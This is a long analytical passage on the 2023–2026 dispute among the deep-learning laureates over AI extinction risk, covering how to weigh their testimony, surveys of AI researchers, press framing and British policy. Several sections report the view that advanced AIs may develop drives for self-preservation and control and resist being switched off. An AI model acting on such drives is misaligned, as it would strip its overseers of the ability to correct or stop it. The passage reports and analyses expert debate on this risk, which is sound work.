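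Goldman also allows for a weaker kind of expertise, in which a person knows the evidence on a question and what the leading researchers make of it, but may not have the right answer. LeCun and Bengio both have some expertise of this kind. Bengio wrote in a comment on von Wendt's post that he had read a few AI safety papers over about a decade but had only recently begun writing on the subject. LeCun has argued with safety researchers since at least 2016. Safety researchers know this literature best, but many of them chose the field because they were already worried, so a novice who defers to them is partly deferring to whatever made them worry.

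Because the laureates invented deep learning, their opinions should still carry weight on how far the technology can go and how well engineers can steer what a network learns, both of which affect the risk. But that work gives them no special authority on whether society would cope.

### Two warnings against one

Suppose a listener starts out 20% confident that the risk from AI is substantial, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that each laureate is three times as likely to issue a warning if the risk is substantial as if it isn't. Two independent warnings multiply the odds by nine, to 9 to 4, and raise the listener's confidence to 69%. If LeCun's dissent is equally strong evidence in the other direction, it divides the odds by three and lowers that confidence to 43%. The dissent cancels one of the two warnings, so the listener is still more than twice as confident as at the start.

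The result depends heavily on whether the warnings are independent. Goldman shows why with a ratio that compares how probable two experts' agreement is if a claim is true and if it is false. Let $D$ mean that the risk is substantial, $X$ that Hinton warns of it and $Y$ that Bengio does. Then

$$\frac{P(X,Y\mid D)}{P(X,Y\mid \text{not }D)}=\frac{P(X\mid D)}{P(X\mid \text{not }D)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,D)}{P(Y\mid X,\text{not }D)}$$

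The last fraction measures how much Bengio's endorsement adds once the listener has heard Hinton's. If Bengio would join Hinton's warning 80% of the time whether or not the danger was real, the fraction is 1 and his endorsement adds nothing. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. Bengio's endorsement would add nothing even if he weren't a follower, as long as he was equally likely to agree with Hinton when Hinton was wrong and when Hinton was right. But it could add something even if he had heard Hinton's reasons first, for example if he thought of objections Hinton had missed and agreed only after finding that they failed.

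| How the listener counts the testimony | After both warnings | After LeCun's dissent |
|---|---|---|
| The warnings are independent | 69% | 43% |
| Bengio's warning multiplies the odds by only 1.5 | 53% | 27% |
| Bengio's warning adds nothing to Hinton's | 43% | 20% |
| The warnings are independent, but the dissent divides the odds by only 1.5 | 69% | 60% |

If the two warnings count as one, the dissent takes the listener back to exactly 20%, where they were before hearing any of the laureates.

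Hinton and Bengio are clearly not fully independent. They have known each other for decades, belonged to the same research programme and began warning the public within months of each other. Both have also shortened their timelines, and if the same models persuaded them, their two opinions rest on one piece of evidence. But LeCun shares most of that background, saw the same models and disagreed. People from this circle evidently don't agree automatically, which is a reason to think Bengio's support for Hinton adds some weight. The second row of the table therefore seems more realistic than the first or third, although nobody can measure the 1.5.

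The last row represents the possibility that LeCun would have dissented in 2023 whatever the evidence. He has dismissed machine takeover since at least 2016, through every change in the technology. Bengio's warning is more informative in this respect because he had to give up an earlier view. But LeCun's opinion may also have stayed the same because it was right, so this is a reason to give his dissent less weight but not to ignore it.

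The same arithmetic applies to other dissenters. If the warnings are independent and Mitchell's dissent counts as much as LeCun's, the 43% falls to 20%. Mitchell and LeCun reached their positions differently, so they may be more independent of each other than Hinton and Bengio are.

### Averaging 10% and one in 100 million

The percentages so far have measured a listener's confidence that the risk is substantial. A listener could instead try to combine the experts' own estimates of the chance of extinction. Hinton accepted 10% as not unreasonable. At the Munk Debate, LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping people out, and Tegmark put the asteroid risk at one in 100 million.

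The ordinary average of the two is 5%. Another common method takes the geometric average of the odds, which means multiplying them and taking the square root:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\frac{10^{-8}}{1-10^{-8}}}\approx 0.000033$$

This is about 0.003%, or one in 30,000. Both averages give the experts equal weight, but they differ by a factor of about 1,500.

The ordinary average suits someone who thinks one of the two men is right but doesn't know which. If the risk is equally likely to be 10% or practically nothing, the average is 5%. The geometric average treats the estimates as two equally good readings on a logarithmic scale of odds, where one in 100 million is a much more extreme claim than 10%. This gives a very confident expert enormous influence. If one expert said exactly zero, the average would be zero whatever the other said.

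This matters for the argument that expert disagreement about whether AI will kill everyone is reason enough for governments to act. The ordinary average more or less guarantees this conclusion, since nothing LeCun says can bring it below half of Hinton's figure. A 5% risk is well above the 1% that Bengio calls unacceptable, whereas 0.003% is far below it. But to reach 0.003%, a listener who reasons in the first way must think there is only about one chance in 3,000 that Hinton is right. Even to get below 1%, they must be more than 90% sure that LeCun is right.

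So the argument works for anyone who gives Hinton's estimate even modest credence, but that credence needs a basis other than the fact that experts disagree. Otherwise any professor could create a case for precaution by announcing a frightening number. Still, even a 0.003% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to about 240,000 deaths on average, which would justify some spending on safety.

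The figures also cover different periods. Hinton was answering a question about roughly ten years. The one in 100 million has no stated period, though it is close to the yearly chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs. If it is a yearly figure, the chance over ten years is one in ten million, which raises the geometric average to about 0.01% and leaves the ordinary average at 5%.

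A bigger problem is that the tiny number was Tegmark's, whereas Field cites a 2023 post by LeCun for an estimate below 1%. Almost all of the gap between the two averages comes from taking a debating comparison literally. If LeCun's figure were 1%, the ordinary average would be 5.5% and the geometric one 3.2%, so the choice of method would hardly matter.

### Three men and a field

A two-to-one split among three laureates is very weak evidence of what other researchers think, partly because the three aren't a random sample of the field. Even if they were, the chance of exactly two being worried would be about 38% whether half the field was worried or 80% of it was.

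The newest large survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers about the future since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

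In one question, respondents estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Of the 1,489 people who answered any of the question's three versions, 51% put the chance at 10% or more and 26% at 25% or more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants and which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes as the largest survey of its kind.

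In October 2023 LeCun appealed to a "silent majority" of AI scientists who believed in the technology's reliability. If he meant that most of them share his view of extinction, the survey contradicts him, because about half of respondents gave a figure of 10% or more, at least ten times the 1% in his post. The survey doesn't show that half the field expects extinction, since the question also covered other permanent losses of human power.

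Answers from the 90% who didn't reply could change the average a lot. If the people who answered average 18% and everybody else would have averaged 2%, the average for everyone invited would be only 3.6%. The survey's leader complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made people underrate the method. But the researchers' answers depend a lot on the wording. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2098. The people who ran the survey can't fully explain the 56-year difference. Researchers whose forecasts shift this much with the wording probably don't have precise views about extinction either.

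Portfolio also notes that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading laboratories, which now publish less at these conferences. Several current and former researchers at these laboratories gave high estimates in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, estimated about 50% without giving a period, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI estimated 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

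These numbers are answers to different questions, so a listener can't average them. They also come from people who chose to speak. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Irving appeared in an interview series by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that found its speakers through its own contacts and says that safety staff are overrepresented. The audience at a public event at Harvard had also chosen to take part, and its average estimate beforehand was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average.

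For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if business continued as usual. But a financial loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so the ratings show wide concern about serious damage but are almost no evidence of how likely the experts think extinction is.

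A smaller survey from October 2026 suggests that many researchers would side with LeCun on one question and with Hinton on another. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had written AI papers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Just over half thought, as LeCun does, that human-level AI still requires a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Almost half expected AI's long-term effect to be good. With so few respondents, these percentages could easily be ten points off, and the article doesn't establish how well the respondents represent the field.

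### Whether the sceptics know the arguments

Field tried to find out why experts disagree. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. About two thirds came from academics, 16% from people in industry and 9% from safety researchers. Respondents rated their familiarity with technical terms and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

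Their answers formed two clusters, which Field calls AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. In the first, people who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. In the second, people expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

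LeCun doesn't fit neatly under either of Field's labels, which combine the question of whether an AI has goals with the question of whether anyone can control it. He wants to build machines that pursue objectives and have something like drives, but he is confident that people will control them.

The clusters are also less opposed than their names suggest. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought such risks were overstated. These views are compatible, and some participants must have held both, since the percentages add up to more than 100.

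People who issue the warnings like the finding about familiarity best. Only 21% of the participants knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

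Some dissenters may doubt the risks because they don't know the safety arguments, but the evidence for this is thin. In the survey, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Worrying about AI could also lead people to read about its dangers, rather than the reverse. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and they are unlikely to have joined it without already taking the subject seriously.

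Field also ran an experiment that counts somewhat against his explanation. Each participant read one of four short texts, including an excerpt in which Russell explains the danger and a magazine article that didn't mention it. Participants' opinions hardly changed, whichever text they read. Reading a short excerpt isn't the same as knowing the literature, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But if ignorance were the main obstacle, a clear explanation from Russell should have made some difference. Russell also explained the coffee machine to LeCun on Facebook in 2019, and it didn't change LeCun's mind.

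### Where the reasoning divides

If the experts know roughly the same facts, something else must explain their disagreement. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for an explanation in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. They used LLMs to break down guests' statements about AI's risks into conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. Two models did each task separately, and a third checked their work against the source and decided the final result.

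The researchers found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same person. Of the 9,182 pairs, 82% were contradictory. They then used the models to identify the premises on which each pair clashed, and to separate root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled another one. The table gives the averages, with the definitional figures calculated as the remainder.

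| Kind of premise | Share of the premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: what leads to what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast: what will be true | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual: what is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative: what is desirable | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional: what a term means | about 5.5% | about 4% |

Facts are the most common premises but a minor source of conflict. About two thirds of the root disagreements are over causal claims or forecasts.

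Koçak and colleagues use LeCun and Yampolskiy as an example. LeCun argued on a podcast that people's AI assistants would block manipulative AIs the way spam filters block junk mail, and that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy compared keeping a superintelligence safe forever to building a perpetual motion machine, since it would require extremely complex software to run for a century or more without a single bug. Both men consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether past successes with countermeasures are any guide to a danger that allows no second attempt.

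Podcast guests are not a representative sample of researchers, and a guest who reached several conclusions counts several times. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196, but they checked only how the models extracted the premises, not how they classified the clashes. The small share of definitional disputes is also surprising given the Munk Debate, where the four speakers never agreed on what counts as a threat. That may be because podcast guests don't have to vote on the wording of a motion. Still, the main result has some independent support from an earlier project, cited by Koçak and colleagues, in which opposing experts spent months discussing AI risk with one another. That project also found that they disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts rather than morals.

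Hinton and LeCun accepted the same facts about the attack on Hugging Face but drew opposite lessons from them. If Hinton and Bengio knew facts that LeCun didn't, a novice would have good reason to side with them. But the three seem to know much the same facts and to disagree about what follows from them, so even a novice who completely trusts all three about neural networks has to choose between their accounts of cause and effect.

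## How the "godfathers divided" story was told and what readers took from it

Newspapers reported that the three "godfathers of AI" had fallen out, with two of them frightened and the third scornful. The three men had shared that nickname for four years before the quarrel. Most readers never compared the laureates' premises.

### A title for one man, then for three

Hinton had the "godfather" title first. A University of Toronto press release of 16 March 2016, *Geoffrey Hinton*, was subtitled "The Godfather of Deep Learning". Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI helped spread the title by introducing Hinton as "known by many to be the godfather of deep learning" on the page for Ng's interview with him, *Heroes of Deep Learning*. "I feel slightly embarrassed by being called the godfather," Hinton told the Daily Telegraph, in a profile that the University of Toronto quoted.

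The title "godfather" became plural with the Turing Award. ACM called the three winners "Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution" on 27 March 2019, and within hours journalists were calling them godfathers. Bloomberg's agency story ran that day as *Three ‘Godfathers of Deep Learning’ Selected for Turing Award* and also as *Canadian artificial intelligence 'godfathers' win Turing Award* (2019), although LeCun is French and worked in New York. Two days later, the student newspaper at LeCun's university called the three "Godfathers of artificial intelligence" (Washington Square News (2019)), and on 2 April Vanian (2019) celebrated them in *Eye on A.I*, a Fortune newsletter.

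The label also widened from "godfather of deep learning," which refers to one technique, to "godfather of AI." All three are authorities on neural networks, as the first label suggests, but the second makes them sound like authorities on anything AI might do, including whether it will kill people.

Nobody used the nickname "godfather" to frame a dispute until the extinction statement of 30 May 2023. The next day Fortune (2023) wrote that Bengio and his "fellow 'godfather'" Hinton had signed it. Futurism then called LeCun the "remaining third 'godfather'" and pointed out that he was the only one of the three who had not signed. Hinton's university, whose earlier profile had recorded his embarrassment at the nickname, presented his fears about humanity's survival under the title *The Godfather in Conversation*.

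The press also called Bengio a godfather of AI. In October 2023 he gave an interview about, among other things, attention-grabbing headlines on AI, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published it as *'AI Godfather' Yoshua Bengio* (2023). Maclean's later described him as surprisingly self-effacing for someone with such a title. The label had reached scholarly journals by 2026, when James Manyika opened his Daedalus conversation with LeCun by calling him one of the godfathers of modern AI (LeCun and Manyika).

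### How reporters built the story

LeCun's remarks in Paris on 13 June 2023 prompted the first wave of articles about the split. Taylor's headline contrasted "one 'A.I. godfather'" with the worried chief executives, and her article named Hinton and Bengio as the two who had regrets about their life's work. She also reported LeCun's reasons, including his turbojet analogy and his point about the off switch.

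Mogg's *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown* described the other two laureates' views more carefully. It quoted Hinton's answer when CBS asked about AI wiping out humanity, "That's not inconceivable", and reported that Bengio thought today's systems were nowhere near posing an existential risk. It also mentioned that Meta had organized the event where LeCun spoke. Readers had to go past the headline, which mentioned only an unnamed godfather who wasn't worried, to learn that the laureates disagreed mainly about future machines.

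*Generative AI fears “preposterously ridiculous” says godfather III*, published by TechHQ, told the story more like a film plot. It described LeCun as "breaking ranks with his fellow godfathers" and closed by inviting readers to bet on the survival of the human race. Unlike most other coverage, it also linked LeCun's relaxed attitude to Meta's position, since the company's language model had leaked and outside programmers were already building on it.

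Reporters could also cover the dissent without presenting it as a split among the "godfathers". A July 2023 ABC News passage, reproduced in the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023), describes "other AI luminaries" who "balked" at the warnings, including LeCun. Alongside him, it quotes Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, who said that much of the talk was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis". Her objection gets more space than his, though she has no Turing Award.

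The Peak covered the disagreement again that October, setting Bengio against LeCun and placing Hinton on "Team AI Might Kill Us All". By 2026 LeCun's opponents were more often company heads. Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) describes him as "a calm, dissenting voice grounded in four decades of actual research" and covers his criticism of Amodei's forecast of white-collar job losses. Readers would need to know that Hinton and Bengio have comparable experience before treating LeCun's as a reason to side with him.

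Forlini combined the two versions on 1 October 2026. She wrote that LeCun was "the only one of the three AI 'godfathers' who is not deeply concerned" about AI's risks, then turned to his attack on Amodei. The next day, Constantin retold the interview, calling LeCun a "Turing Award winner" and presenting Amodei as his opponent, and De Agostini called LeCun a pioneer of deep learning.

Two days after that, Libération published an interview with another eminent dissenter, Michael I. Jordan, an emeritus professor at Berkeley. It appeared in English as *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026). Jordan calls superintelligence a science-fiction term. He thinks such talk is harmless in private but very harmful once it dominates public debate. In 2019 he argued that the name "artificial intelligence" was misleading, and he says it was obvious that the name would create hysteria.

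| Article | Who is called a godfather | Whom the dissenter opposes | Arguments given | Employer named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor, June 2023 | All three laureates | Hinton and Bengio | Yes, LeCun's | Meta |
| AI Now Institute (ABC News), July 2023 | Nobody | People who warn of extinction | Yes, mostly West's | Meta |
| The Peak, October 2023 | All three laureates | Bengio, with Hinton on his side | Briefly, on both sides | Meta |
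| Capacity, May 2026 | LeCun | Chief executives, above all Amodei | Yes, on their motives | AMI Labs |
| Forlini, October 2026 | All three laureates | Hinton and Bengio, then Amodei and Altman | Yes, on the rogue agents | AMI Labs |
| Cerf, October 2026 | Nobody | Silicon Valley "doomers" | Yes, Jordan's | Inria, a French research institute |

Six articles are too few to show how common each version was, but they show how much the choice of opponent matters. LeCun is outnumbered two to one when the opponents are Hinton and Bengio, but he appears as the independent scientist when they are chief executives with products to sell, although he now has a company of his own. All six articles name an employer, but that doesn't help readers who can't see how the employer would benefit. The Perfil columnist made the connection by remarking that LeCun is a competitor as well as a godfather.

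Forlini's description of LeCun is accurate, but it is based only on the prizewinners, whom the ACM committee chose for their engineering. Jordan, whom the journal Science once described as the most influential computer scientist, supervised Bengio's postdoctoral research at MIT. If the committee had included him, reporters would have had two godfathers on each side.

Describing the godfathers as split two to one also leaves out a change in Bengio's outlook. In January 2026 he said that his confidence in humanity's future had grown "by a big margin" over the past year, according to HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume*, though he was still deeply concerned.

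Headlines alone could confuse a reader even more. Fortune has used the "godfather" label in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article on Bengio's extinction warning, and for both sides of the dispute within a single week. On 26 September 2026 it published *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), about Hinton, and five days later it published Forlini's article about an AI godfather with "zero concerns".

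### Evidence about false balance

Critics of this kind of coverage sometimes call it false balance: giving two positions equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion behind them is unequal. Most research on false balance concerns climate change.

In *Balance as bias*, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004) examined how four leading American newspapers treated the human contribution to global warming, using a random sample of 636 articles published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were causing the warming and the view that natural variation could explain it. Another 35% presented both views but stressed the human contribution, 6% presented only the human contribution, and the remaining 6% mainly cast doubt on it. By following the ordinary rule of quoting both sides, reporters had made a question on which most scientists agreed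 look open.

The habit later faded. Lucy McAllister and colleagues (2021) examined 4,856 newspaper articles published in five English-speaking countries between 2005 and 2019 and found that about 90% represented the science accurately.

Counting articles doesn't show how they affect readers, so Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, ran experiments, reported in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). He used questions that a panel of experts had voted on, largely agreeing on some and splitting on others. Every participant saw the full count of experts who took each side, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side.

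People who read the comments distinguished less clearly between questions with a strong expert consensus and those without one, and they saw less agreement among the experts overall. Even where the experts largely agreed, these readers were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. If a panel splits 38 to 2, the dissenters are 5% of the panel but supply half of the comments. Readers seem to give the comments some weight even when they can see the real count, which news articles rarely print.

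Other experiments support this. Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke (2013) gave students different versions of a news article about the discredited link between vaccines and autism. Those who read a version with claims on both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more inclined to think that medical experts were divided. John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker (2017) found that balanced coverage of climate change lowered people's estimates of how much scientists agree, especially among supporters of free markets. The effect largely disappeared when people first read about the consensus or about the tactic of presenting a false debate.

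### Why AI is a harder case than climate

Calling balance false requires knowing the true balance. For climate change, Cook and another group of colleagues had measured it in 2013 by reading the summaries of nearly 12,000 scientific papers. Of the papers that took a position on the cause of recent warming, 97% said people were causing it. Physicists can also compare their models with more than a century of temperature records.

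With no past cases from which to estimate the risk of extinction from AI, the nearest thing to a measured consensus is the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, which most of the invited researchers didn't answer. About half of those who did put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of human power at 10% or more. On whether the risk reaches 10%, an article with one worried and one unworried scientist therefore closely matches the respondents' split, while one with two worried laureates and LeCun slightly underrepresents his side. Probably far fewer researchers agree with LeCun that the risk is nearly zero, so giving that view equal space would overstate its support.

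Treating Hinton and LeCun as opposing sides would create false balance on some questions. In an interview recorded in December 2024, Hinton said that leading researchers disagree about when AI will become more intelligent than people, but that "there's very little disagreement on the fact that it will happen" (*Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, 2024). LeCun agrees that it will. An article that cited them as evidence that scientists are divided over whether superintelligence is possible would mislead readers, although Mitchell and Jordan could fairly object that they don't share Hinton and LeCun's view.

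In the same interview, Hinton said that anybody who says it's all going to be fine is crazy, and so is anybody who thinks AI will inevitably take over. He thought we don't know what will happen. The summary "Hinton fears extinction, LeCun doesn't" therefore makes a disagreement about how uncertain to be look like one between two predictions.

Hinton's own history also gives little support to the idea that readers should follow a majority of experts. When he was about nine, he heard a radio programme about continental drift, which nearly all geologists then considered rubbish. He said the memory helped him persist with neural networks when almost everyone in computer science thought they were hopeless. LeCun, who persisted alongside him, could use the same story to defend standing alone among the laureates. A headcount is evidence of what experts believe, and a reporter should get it right,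 but people with no records to check those beliefs against have less reason to trust it than climate scientists do.

Dissenters can also complain about false balance. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is science fiction will object to any article that gives it half the space. Cerf wrote in October 2026 that the doomers' alarm had become the dominant discourse within a few weeks, and Jordan called his summer "totally frustrating". By these accounts, the dissenters were struggling to get coverage.

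### The experiment nobody has run

Researchers have studied the tone of AI news more than its treatment of disagreement. In *What they're not telling you about ChatGPT*, Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins (2023) sorted 671 British newspaper headlines from January to May 2023 by theme. The most common theme was impending danger, which accounted for more than a third of the headlines. But their sample ends just as the laureates' split became news, and a count of themes doesn't show how often reporters set one expert against another.

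No published experiment seems to have tested how the split itself affects readers. Hoes and Gilardi varied whether people read about catastrophe, present harms or benefits, but not whether experts disagreed. The Munk audience watched two of the laureates disagree and moved 3 points towards the dissenters, but they also heard an evening of arguments. Koehler's results make it plausible that quoting LeCun beside Hinton makes researchers look more divided, but they don't show whether, or how much, this reduces readers' worry about extinction. People might find disagreement among the inventors more alarming than unanimous reassurance from people they had never heard of.

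A simple experiment could measure how LeCun's dissent affects readers. One group would read the extinction statement with no names attached. A second would also learn that Hinton and Bengio signed it, and a third would learn both this and that LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, rejects it. All three groups would estimate the risk and say whether preventing it should be a priority. LeCun's dissent would have cancelled the endorsements if the third group answered like the first, and made no difference if it answered like the second.

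A fourth group could read the same material as the third, plus the results of a survey of researchers, to test whether those results correct the impression left by three famous people. The experimenters could also call LeCun a godfather of AI for half the readers in the third group and Meta's former chief AI scientist for the rest, to test what effect the "godfather" title has.

The researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 50% to 45%. That is feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi had 4,800 people in their largest study.

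### What the polls can and can't show

Many Americans were worried about AI before any laureate publicly raised an alarm. In January 2023, two months before the pause letter, Monmouth University found that 55% were very or somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in 2015. Neither the 2023 warnings nor LeCun's response can explain that increase.

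Later polls used different questions. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. In May, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% thought AI posed risks to humanity, while 22% disagreed and the rest were unsure. Someone who expects AI to cause disinformation and unemployment could agree that it poses risks to humanity without expecting it to kill anyone. The difference between 46% and 61% is therefore not evidence of growing alarm.

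In early June, days after the extinction statement appeared, the research organization Rethink Priorities asked Americans about it. About 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Of these polls, this one comes closest to measuring support for an extinction warning, but it took place before LeCun's remarks in Paris. Repeating the question a few weeks later might have revealed a change, but a pollster couldn't have separated the effect of his remarks from that of the European Parliament's approval of its draft AI law the day after he spoke.

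YouGov repeated its question in mid-2025, after two years in which LeCun had repeatedly dismissed the warnings in interviews, and found that 43% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. The 3-point difference from the earlier poll is about the margin of error for a sample of 1,000 people, so concern may not have changed.

The warnings and the dissent could both have changed people's minds, even though the poll shows concern falling by only 3 points. For example, the warnings alone might have raised concern by 10 points and the dissent lowered it by 13. The poll would show the same fall if the dissent had no effect and people had simply grown used to chatbots. The trend reflects everything that happened between polls, including Hinton's Nobel Prize, news about jobs and people's own experience with AI. Isolating the effect of the dissent would require comparing otherwise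 similar people who had and hadn't heard of it. Comparing people who follow AI news with people who don't wouldn't work, because the two groups differ in many other ways.

A trend in public concern can still rule out some claims. A collapse after June 2023 would have made it hard to maintain that the public was listening to the warnings, while a doubling would have ruled out the claim that the dissent had neutralized them. Neither had happened by 2025. The polls also measure how worried people are, not what they believe experts think, although Koehler's experiments suggest that LeCun's dissent would affect that belief first.

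All these polls predate the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, so they can't show how Americans felt in the autumn of 2026. Forlini thinks the public is terrified, but she gives no figure. Perfil retells a scene from her interview with LeCun in a New York café, in which a woman at the next table who had no idea who he was learned that he was an eminent AI scientist and asked whether AI was going to kill us. Someone like her may have heard that AI could end humanity without knowing that any godfather disagreed.

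## What the split changed in lawmaking

Since 2023, lawmakers in favour of strict rules on AI have been able to quote Hinton and Bengio, and those against have been able to quote LeCun or Ng. The dissent did not neutralize the warnings, which still affected policy in Britain and California after the dissenters had answered them, though less than Hinton and Bengio wanted.

Showing that a politician agreed with a scientist is easier than showing that the scientist influenced them. A governor who repeats LeCun's argument may have heard it from a lobbyist or thought of it alone. A document that names the scientist or quotes a statement they signed is better evidence of influence, as is a decision to appoint the scientist as an adviser. Even then, the politician may have decided first and looked for an expert to support the decision afterwards.

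### Britain before and after Bletchley

The British government was already working on advanced AI when the extinction statement appeared. On 29 March 2023 it announced an expert taskforce, and in April it provided £100 million, largely to build up British capability and encourage the use of safe models. On 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a global summit on AI safety. In July the government disbanded its AI Council, which had promoted the use of AI in business, and in September it renamed the taskforce to stress the risks of the most advanced systems. This chronology comes from *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which thought this change of emphasis had gone too far.

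The eight-day gap proves little, since officials had probably been planning a summit for longer than that. But Sunak made the connection himself. In a speech on 26 October he read out the extinction statement and attributed it to hundreds of leading experts. He also said that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk yet and that some experts thought it would never happen, but he still held the summit.

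At Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm, but they did not mention extinction. The government also turned the taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, with about £400 million to spend by the end of the decade, and backed an international report on the science of AI safety, with Bengio as its chair.

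LeCun and Ng signed a different appeal, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which came out just before the summit and eventually gathered 1,821 signatures. The signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, but argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called the idea that only tight, proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power.

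The statement doesn't mention extinction either, although it looks like the dissenters' answer to Bletchley. Its signatories said their views sometimes diverged, and they included two researchers from Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. Someone who feared extinction could sign it without contradiction if they thought outside scrutiny was the best way to find dangerous faults.

The statement did show governments that eminent people would oppose restrictions on open models. Two serving ministers signed it, Jean-Noël Barrot of France and Audrey Tang of Taiwan. Barrot's signature is poor evidence of LeCun's influence, because a French digital minister had a commercial reason to support openness whatever LeCun thought. Mistral, a French developer of open models, was one of France's best hopes in AI, and its chief executive also signed.

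### What the Lords concluded

The Lords committee began its inquiry in July 2023, heard 41 expert witnesses and published its report in February 2024. Its summary called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities. The summary appears to support LeCun, but the body of the report is more cautious. There the committee wrote that no existing system could pose such a risk and that experts disagreed about the long term. It described the likelihood as a "remote chance", and thought it "almost certain" that no such catastrophe would happen within three years and "highly likely" that none would happen within ten.

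British intelligence analysts use "remote chance" to mean at most about 5% and "highly likely" to mean 80–90%. If the committee was using that scale, its ten-year judgment implied a 10–20% chance of an existential catastrophe within the decade, which is no lower than the figure Hinton accepted in 2026. That is too high to be a remote chance, so the committee was probably using at least one of the phrases loosely. A minister who read only the word "exaggerated" would have missed this inconsistency.

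The witnesses had different views. Russell told the committee that LLMs were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were a piece of the puzzle. He thought they still lacked the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, and he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to add it. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the LLM company Cohere, did not see a strong existential risk from LLMs.

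The committee's footnotes reflect the laureates' dispute. The committee cited a Reuters story about Hinton to show that some experts were worried, and the extinction statement for the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. In its discussion of regulatory capture, it cited a Bloomberg story in which Hassabis rejected Meta's criticisms. The story was published three days after LeCun had accused him of lobbying.

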